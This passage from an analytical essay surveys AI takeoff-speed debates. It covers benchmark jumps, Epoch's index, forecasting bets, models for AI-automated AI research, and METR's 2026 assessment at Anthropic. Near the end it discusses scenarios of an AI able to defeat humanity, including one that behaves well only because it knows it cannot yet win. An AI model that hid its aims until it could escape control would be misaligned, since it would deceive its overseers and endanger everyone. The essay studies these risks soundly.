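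Scoring methods don't explain every sudden jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring. Jumps caused by scoring can also matter in practice. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the right total, and an AI working alone with 99 per cent reliability per step will often fail a task that takes a hundred steps.

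Astral Codex Ten gives an imaginary example in which an AI's IQ triples every year, but researchers can only measure it roughly. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it rises from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it rises from 66 to 200, even though the growth rate is the same in both years.

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but it could not predict all of GPT-4's abilities. On one reasoning test, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 suddenly reversed the trend.

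The largest recent jump on a single test came on ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into small, unfamiliar interactive worlds and measures how efficiently it learns to act in them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the worlds and the best models scored under 1 per cent. By summer Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 easily led the test, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent in the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so much of the result depends on the software around the model.

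Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level mathematics problems, followed much the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that an Anthropic model scored below 10 per cent in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 reached 88 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

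These cases make smooth progress less reassuring. If a dangerous ability depends on many steps going right, people watching the average may get only a few months' notice before it appears. They would still have seen the average rise for years, unlike in the basement scenario.

### The Epoch index up to November 2026

Any one test can jump, so Epoch combines many. Its index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model, as Epoch AI explains. The method resembles the one Epoch describes for a companion index in mathematics, where the chance that a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty *b* is

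1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

and *a* is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. On a scale like this, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of solving a given problem by a fixed amount. A straight line on the chart therefore means that the odds are growing exponentially, so "steady" progress is faster than it looks.

GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. If the trend line for reasoning models continued, the record would be about 168 in the second week of November. Epoch gave a 90 per cent range of 164 to 174 for a new record-holder. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

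That is at the top of the range, but 6 points is only about five months of progress at 14 points a year. In its study of past technologies, AI Impacts recorded only jumps equal to more than ten years of progress.

Part of the 6 points may also come from revisions to the scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Epoch later put them at 169 and 166. The trend line uses data as of 1 September, so November's scores may be 2 or 3 points high relative to it.

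Even after subtracting 3 points, the record rose at about 20 points a year between June and November. Five months is too short to establish another change of pace, but this period fits an accelerating takeoff better than any other part of the index.

### Through the human range

In 2006 Yudkowsky imagined an AI going from village idiot to Einstein in a month or so. Mathematics offers a rough test of that speed. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a set of competition problems in 2021 and gave it to a few people. A computer-science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90. Google's Minerva scored 50 per cent in June 2022, and o1 scored about 95 in September 2024. AI therefore took more than two years to cross a range that covers only the upper part of human ability. Less than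 two years after o1, Claude Fable 5 was solving most of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

Progress on other work has been slower. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. Epoch researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, including designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the October result as "not yet". The next month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two models at the top of the index did not meet the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

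Picturing all humans as a single dot on a line of intelligence has therefore been a poor guide to AI progress. AI passed the best people in some subjects while it was still worse than an ordinary employee in others. This unevenness spreads the transition over years and gives people time to react. AI could still overtake people quickly in the remaining fields, since a success rate that rises sixfold in nine months soon stops being low.

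The expectation that failed most clearly was that AI would have little effect on the world before takeoff. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon be running if they used cheap models. The economy as a whole has changed much less. The four-year doubling of world output in Christiano's test has not begun, so the test can't yet be settled.

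### How far ahead the leader gets

GPT-4 gave OpenAI the longest lead in Epoch's data. Until July 2023, the best model from another company in those data was Google's PaLM 2-L, which scored 115 to GPT-4's 126, though with a wide margin of error. At the rate of progress then, an 11-point gain took almost two years. Anthropic caught up with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, less than a year after GPT-4's release. OpenAI's lead shrank because its rivals were improving faster than the highest score was rising.

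Leads have since been shorter. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek passed their scores with R1, whose parameters anyone could download. Of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on the index up to June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one. In November Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 eight days after the Claude model's release.

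Which model is ahead depends on the subject. When GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, Lee found that it led in mathematics with 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Models that anyone can download are further behind. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best of them six or seven months behind the leading models.

Hanson's argument about leaks predicted the small gaps between companies' public scores much better than Yudkowsky's comparison of AI projects to separate species. Companies have hired one another's staff, published many of their methods and studied one another's products. Public scores leave out unreleased models, so the true gaps may be larger. Even a lead of a few months could still be decisive if AI research sped up enough.

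### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano forecast whether an AI would be good enough by 2025 to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano put the probability at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad up to then. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of their bet.

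Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit. Without one, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both thought failure much more likely than success.

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems then needed two to three days. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini scored 35, the minimum for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the 4.5-hour limit for each exam. Google had given it extra reinforcement training and a collection of good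 solutions. The contest's graders certified the result.

OpenAI announced a gold-level score of its own. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model used no tools and the method was not specific to the task. The result surprised many people even inside OpenAI.

Readers first discussed whether these results met the exact conditions, but a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed this, so Yudkowsky won. Christiano's more confident forecast held, because neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under his rule.

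Before the outcome was known, Christiano wrote down how a gold medal should change his views. He might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. He would also conclude that he had been too confident about what the future would look like. But he said the bet had little to do with whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automatic theorem-proving.

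This distinction was sensible, and the way AI reached the medal supports it. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI noted that the best general language models could already solve two of the six problems on a similar American exam. Afterwards it argued that the gold showed little new, since Gemini had solved a fairly hard problem from that exam in May. So AI reached gold in visible steps, but much sooner than Christiano had expected. That counts against his view of how fast AI would progress, but hardly at all against his claim that weaker versions come first.

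The question was also a poor test of the larger dispute. Yudkowsky had first offered events he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but Christiano also considered that unlikely before the dangerous period.

### Yudkowsky's record and Hanson's

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's forecasting record. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom no more weight than the view of another intelligent person who had studied the subject for years. He listed six examples, including a 1999 guess that dangerous nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He acknowledged that he had picked them to make his case and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky.

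Garfinkel's third example was the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. He thought Yudkowsky's side had relied on the AI of its day, when researchers mostly wrote programs instead of training networks, and that Hanson's emphasis on computing power and content fitted the next decade better. He also recalled that Yudkowsky, when pressed by Hanson, had suggested that once an AI had nanotechnology, output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Garfinkel thought such a claim needed far stronger support than the simplicity of the brain and the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

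One reader called the post cherry-picked and partly unfair, because Yudkowsky had disowned his earliest forecasts and the 2001 forecast about his own team's AI came with a warning that it was only a guess. The reader still expected progress to be highly discontinuous, so he did not accept that events had refuted the 2008 view. He also doubted that the case for AI being dangerous depended much on whether takeoff lasted a week or four years.

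He then said that Hanson had done worse and that Christiano thought so too. He later corrected the claim about Christiano, who disagreed with Hanson on several points but thought Hanson had come out of the debate looking better on discontinuity and on competition between projects.

The case against Hanson is still substantial. The brain emulations he forecast do not exist. In 2012 he reported that AI researchers he had asked typically said their own fields had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability in 20 years. He inferred that the rest would take two to four centuries. Someone who relied on that estimate would have been much less prepared for GPT-4 than someone who relied on Yudkowsky.

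Yudkowsky thinks he erred by being too cautious. In September 2021 he wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalized "much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson, and that reality could be more extreme than the parts of his theory he felt sure of. He was right about generality, since one simple method worked for translation, programming and mathematics, which people would not have expected from Hanson's picture of many separate tools.

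But the remark covers only one of their disagreements. An AI that becomes general early by training on vast amounts of text in a data centre is even harder for a small team to build in a basement than the AI of 2008 was. Yudkowsky better predicted how much a simple design could learn and how soon, while Hanson better predicted who would build it, what it would cost and whether rivals would keep up. The plan for a small, secretive team depended on those last three points.

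Hanson still thinks a sudden takeoff is unlikely. In March 2023, when ChatGPT was alarming many people, he wrote that such a takeoff would require several unlikely things to happen together. One system would have to find a much bigger improvement than any before it, the improvement would have to work across an unusually wide range of tasks, and the system's owners and rivals would have to fail to notice in time. He thought language models had made none of these much more likely. The first two are harder to dismiss after the transformer, which was an unusually general improvement, though it spread to the whole industry before anyone could use it to get far ahead.

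## Language models that do AI research and the return of self-improvement

Hanson wrote this in March 2023, when a language model could help a researcher with her code but could not do her job. Good's and Yudkowsky's forecasts were about what would happen once machines could do that job, and steady progress before that point is weak evidence about what happens after it. By November 2026, AI was doing a large part of the work at the companies that build it, and people finally had some measurements to argue about.

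### How models help to build their successors

AI companies improve their models mostly by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually test new ideas by training many small models, then use the ideas that worked to train one large model, which can take tens of thousands of chips. AI agents, models that can operate a computer for hours on their own, now do much of this work. They write code, start experiments, watch for failures and analyse the results.

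Language models that do AI research create a loop in which AI improves AI. The model helps people make another model, which has to be trained separately, whereas a seed AI was supposed to rewrite itself.

That makes the loop slower, because a large training run can take weeks or months and needs chips that somebody has to buy and power. Companies can make smaller improvements faster by giving an existing model extra training or better software. People also get a chance to test each new model before they rely on it, but this is less of a safeguard if they leave the testing to AI as well.

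### Davidson's model of 2023

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a detailed model of how this kind of loop might speed up progress. He measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20 per cent of the economy's mental work, weighted by its value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of that work. Most of that period comes before AI matches people at everything, so his figures aren't comparable with Bostrom's.

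The model's central quantity is effective compute, which combines the amount of computing in the largest training run with the quality of the software:

effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson guessed that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If human effort alone raised effective compute about threefold a year, going from 20 per cent to full automation would take eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gave 12 years. Letting AI do a growing share of the research cut that to five years, and the median was about three years when he varied all the uncertain inputs.

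| Chance that takeoff is at least this quick | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

His own estimates are more spread out because he adjusted for things the model ignored, such as delays in putting AI to use and some kinds of sudden jumps. He also guessed that AI would go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year, because by then AI would have increased the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

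The simulation assumed that AI would improve continuously as effective compute grew, by extending known methods, so it could not have produced the basement scenario. It is useful because it shows how a takeoff of a year or so can follow from ordinary assumptions about research and investment, without a secret insight.

### Can software improve itself fast enough?

Davidson's 2023 model included building better chips, and new chip factories take years. Researchers later modeled whether better software alone could drive a takeoff. If the number of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which then find still better software. In 2025, Davidson, by then at Forethought, and Daniel Eth called the runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion.

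The self-improvement loop accelerates if the returns to research, usually written *r*, are above 1. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, which is less time when *r* is above 1. In the growth equation, the exponent *a* equals 2 − 1/*r*.

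Suppose that the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Time for the second doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 months | 3 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Even if *r* is 0.8, which means progress keeps slowing down, ten doublings take only about two years.

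Estimates of *r* are close to 1. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated it for several kinds of software. They had the best data for the chess program Stockfish, and their estimate for it was about 0.8. Most of their other estimates were above 1, with wide margins of error. In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that *r* would be about 1.2 when AI first took over AI research, but allowed for anything from 0.4 to 3.6, and expected it to fall as software approached its limits. They put the chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year at about 60 per cent, and more than ten years at about 20 per cent.

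These figures are better than any available in 2008, but they don't settle much. They are based on a period when the number of researchers and their computing power grew together, so it is hard to tell from them what a huge number of extra researchers could do without extra chips.

### Waiting for experiments

A million tireless AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, then however much thinking a company adds, a fixed supply of computing limits how fast research can go. When thinking and computing start out equally important, the maximum speed-up is

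2^(σ/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.5, unlimited thinking only doubles the pace of research. At 0.8 research becomes 16 times as fast, and at 0.9 it becomes 512 times as fast. If σ is 1 or more, the speedup has no maximum.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on four leading AI companies. Their first version gave about 2.6, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips. They then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, and that each experiment gets more expensive as the models grow. With those assumptions, the same data gave a σ of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips. An explosion is possible only if the first estimate is right, and we can't tell from four companies' data whether it is.

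Clever researchers can get more out of each chip by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and stopping the bad ones early. But some improvements may work only at large scale, and researchers would miss these in small experiments.

### What METR and OpenAI found in November 2026

METR, a non-profit, tests how well AI does long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

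The pace has since increased. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold at the earlier doubling time of seven months. If it continued, the horizon would reach a person's working year, about 2,000 hours, in less than two years.

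A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks have checkable answers, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the self-improvement loop because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, and nobody can check that choice automatically.

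OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of its staff's research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or roughly $600,000 over a working year, and the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day.

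OpenAI's figures cover real work, which makes them more relevant than benchmark scores. But staff choose which tasks to give the agents, so part of the rise may come from people learning what agents are good at. Staff may instead have started to delegate harder tasks, in which case the figures would understate the improvement.

An AI that can complete tasks doesn't necessarily help produce better models sooner. METR investigated whether AI was doing so at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, with access to internal data and interviews with employees. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and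 saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the estimate concerns "well specified tasks", where AI is strongest.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz, who believes the estimate, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

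In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the evidence strongly suggests that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but is only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He divides the self-improvement loop into three steps: better models do more research work, more research work increases total research effort (which also depends on computing), and more effort produces better models. He is now much more confident in the first step because models turned out to be much more useful for research than he had thought.

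On the second, the pace had roughly doubled without being limited by computing. That counts against the strictest views about bottlenecks, because a σ of 0.4 in the formula above would have limited the gain to about 1.6 times. But a σ of two-thirds allows a fourfold gain before research stalls, and nothing measured at Anthropic so far rules out that value. Davidson concludes that the explosion "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects progress to become two or three times as fast once AI does all the research, and he doesn't think people are ready for that either.

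### A forecast for 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence in 2027. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario had projected. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

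METR's assessment of Anthropic changed forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its usual rate, five months earlier than in the scenario. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

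The group extended the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, and got a date between July and September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave the middle of 2028. The group also ran its older computer model many times and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure. In half of those runs, a superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027.

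The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from the same company or on METR's interpretation of it. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the older model, the most aggressive one, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent. The February date therefore comes from unusual runs of a model whose latest prediction had been poor. The date also depends on where the true figure falls in METR's range. If Anthropic is progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase, AI's contribution is about 1.2 times. That would be consistent with the 1.15 to 1.3 that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

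Lifland and his colleagues assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI down much, which may turn out to be wrong. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked the industry to slow its work that month.

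If the forecast is right, the takeoff would be fast by most definitions but would look very little like the basement scenario. Several large companies would be close to the lead, outside testers would be reporting on their progress, and the public would have been using earlier models for years.

### An economy that has hardly changed

There is little sign of this in the American economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what the United States would have produced without the boom in data centres. Companies were spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, but the boom had raised output by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the money went on imported equipment, which doesn't count toward American output. The effect was about 0.6 per cent when the estimate included the rise in share prices, which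 encourages people to spend.

These figures measure the effect of building and investing in AI, not what people produce with it. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, thinks AI has also begun to make workers slightly more productive, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far, and that the recent rise in American productivity mostly began before people were using generative AI.

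Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A few tenths of a per cent in one country is far below that pace, but a four-year doubling could still come first. If world growth went from 5 per cent to 15, then 40, then 60, output would rise 2.7-fold in four years. But if the AI Futures Project is right and the economy follows quickly, there may not be enough time for a four-year doubling. After three years of 3 per cent growth, output would have to grow by 83 per cent in the fourth year to complete it. The takeoff could then count as fast, even after a decade of visible AI progress.

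AI has so far sped up AI research much more than it has sped up the economy. Christiano expected people to see the effects on growth first, while Kokotajlo complained that economic output is a late signal. The record so far fits Kokotajlo's view better. A software company can start using a better model the day it is ready, but most of the rest of the economy takes longer.

### AI as normal technology

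Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, see that delay as the main reason not to expect a fast takeoff. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they rearranged their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, because people have to invent the method, turn it into products and then change how they work, and each step happens at its own speed.

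Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. A hospital needs evidence that a system is safe, and collecting it takes time however clever the system is. Developers of self-driving cars had to learn from real roads in small steps because going faster was too risky. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence always brings much more power. For example, nobody can forecast an election far beyond a certain accuracy, because too much depends on chance. In another essay that year, they argued there is no threshold of ability beyond which AI would suddenly have huge effects.

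This is a strong argument about hospitals and factories, and the output figures support it. It is much weaker for AI research, where the company that makes the tool also uses it, a failed experiment harms nobody, and a computer can score many of the results. An AI could become far more capable inside a company while other businesses were still reorganizing their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to AI research only if research itself has slow steps that AI can't speed up. METR's results on judgement offer some support for that. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks. But models have improved on those tasks too, so the support may not last.

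### A design closer to the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it learned as the brain does, thinks a sudden takeoff is still likely, though his reason has little to do with language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that these models get most of their ability from imitating what people have written. Humans, however, worked out farming, mathematics and rockets over generations without anyone to copy. Byrnes thinks they did it with a fairly simple learning method that researchers will one day discover.

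An AI that imitates human writing is useful early, because even clumsy imitations have some value. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to be nearly useless until it can work things out well for itself, and by then it would be close to surpassing people. He guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research might separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. This would answer Christiano's argument that a slightly worse machine always comes first and changes the world. The worse machine would still come first, but people would have little use for it, especially if language models could already do the same jobs.

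The brain shows that such a design is possible, but not that the last stretch is short. A human child with the full design takes about twenty years to become a useful scientist. A computer might learn faster, but it would still need things to learn from. Nobody has built a working version, so no data support the figure of 30 person-years. But others share Byrnes's doubts about language models. Around the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported that a growing number of researchers considered them a dead end and wanted new architectures.

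Language models could also find the new design. If 10,000 AI agents could divide the work perfectly, they would do 30 person-years of it in about a day. Research never divides that well, but the example shows how gradual progress with one kind of AI might lead to a jump with another. A company with that many agents would probably make the discovery before anyone in a basement did, and its rivals would have agents looking for the same thing.

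### The 2025 dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, wrote in a review that their case still depended on a fast takeoff, although the book said little about one. If AI improves gradually, people can study weaker systems, make mistakes that don't kill anyone and correct them. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism and thought people could use weaker AIs to help make stronger ones safe.

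Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first time that it could defeat humanity if it tried. Until then, people can learn only from AIs that could not have succeeded. A method that worked on all of those AIs may fail on the first one capable of defeating humanity, and nobody would get a second try. The book's own story supports Harms. Its fictional AI is slow to make itself much smarter, partly because it can't be sure that a smarter version would share its goals, and it does humanity terrible harm before it becomes superintelligent.

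Harms is right about the logic. A general who has only seen an army on exercise doesn't know what it will do in a coup, even if it has grown by one soldier a day. But the speed of takeoff affects how useful the earlier evidence is. If two months of ordinary progress separate the last safe model from the first dangerous one, the two will probably have similar goals and flaws, and years of tests on their predecessors will be some evidence about both. If the dangerous model has a new design, those tests may be almost no help in predicting what it will do. The main danger in a gradual takeoff is an AI that behaves well because it knows it can't yet win, and more time helps with that only if people can find out what the AI would do once it could win.

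Collier's criticism therefore undermines the certainty of the book's conclusion more than the argument for it. Someone can believe that humanity gets only one try at the first AI able to defeat it and still think that gradual progress toward that AI makes success much more likely.

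## Whether the focus came from forecasts or from leverage

Harms could say in 2025 that the case for danger didn't need a fast takeoff. But much of the research that MIRI and its allies had done since 2000 made far more sense if takeoff would be fast. There are three plausible explanations for why people did this research. They may have thought a fast takeoff was likely. They may have thought it unlikely, but believed their work would matter most if it happened. Or they may have adopted the scenario from whoever introduced them to the subject, because it came with a list of things to do and they saw no other way to help.

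### What each explanation predicts

| Reason for the focus | Probability people would state | Reasons they would give | What they would do once a fast takeoff looked less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | High, usually above a half | Evidence that a jump is coming | Move to other work |
| Leverage | Possibly low | Too little time and too few people if it happens | Carry on, unless it became very improbable or less neglected |
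| Inheritance | Vague or none | A book or a respected person | Feel lost, or carry on for new reasons |

People can easily give reasons that didn't drive their choices, so the last column is the most informative, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a researcher thinks that, if a fast takeoff happens, an hour of work on it will do 20 times as much good as an hour on preventing pandemics. She should stay as long as she gives a fast takeoff more than a 5 per cent chance. If her estimate drops from 60 per cent to 30, she will stay, and an observer may conclude that the forecast never mattered to her, even though she would leave if it dropped to 3.

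### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Yudkowsky's record best fits the explanation that the focus came from forecasts. When he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, it aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, according to a later strategy update (MIRI, 2024). The founders assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making AI safe. He therefore expected a takeoff before he thought it dangerous, so the expectation can't have come from a wish to do the most useful safety work.

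Yudkowsky went on defending fast takeoff as a forecast. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* he called sharp jumps the "dominant probability". In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, he compared his case to that of a prosecutor with evidence for several versions of events, all of which end in first-degree murder. He also liked to check whether an argument would fit on a T-shirt, and one that did was "what happens if computers are doing the research?"

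Having several arguments for a sudden takeoff helps only if they can fail separately. If three routes to one are independent and each has a 30 per cent chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 66 per cent. If all three depend on the same assumption, such as that improvements don't get much harder to find, the chance may be little more than 30 per cent. Leverage plays no part in this argument, whether or not the routes are independent.

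In 2021 Yudkowsky was still disputing the forecast of a slow takeoff. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) thought this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. He never lost enough confidence in his own forecast to show what he would have done without it.

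He was also motivated by caution. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* points to a distinction in his 2001 writing between a conservative prediction and a conservative decision. Predicting that a river won't flood this year is conservative in the first sense, and building a house uphill anyway is conservative in the second. The reasoning behind the second is close to the leverage argument but simpler, because the builder only has to think that one kind of mistake would be much worse than the other, without judging where an extra hour of work does the most good.

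Bostrom gave both a forecast and an argument from leverage. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but Tomasik, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, picks out two passages of *Superintelligence* that don't depend on that forecast. In one, Bostrom claims that most early preparations for a slow takeoff will become obsolete. In the other, he argues that individuals will have more influence over what happens if governments are slow to notice how much AI matters. He therefore suggests that activists may want to plan mostly for that case, even if they think it more likely that governments and other big players will end up in charge.

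This argument rests almost entirely on leverage, and it comes from the author of the field's best-known book. Tomasik warned readers not to confuse acting as if governments will get involved late with believing that they will. Readers could easily have made that mistake, because a book that spends most of its pages on one kind of scenario reads like a forecast of it, regardless of what the author says on page 85.

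### Cotton-Barratt, Ord and Christiano

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the most direct testimony for leverage. In August 2014 they wrote that the community had "internalised" the case for working on fast takeoff. They also called the community's focus sensible and described it as a hedge. They knew many of the people involved, but they quoted nobody and gave no probabilities. They could see that the field was working on fast takeoff, but all three explanations predict that.

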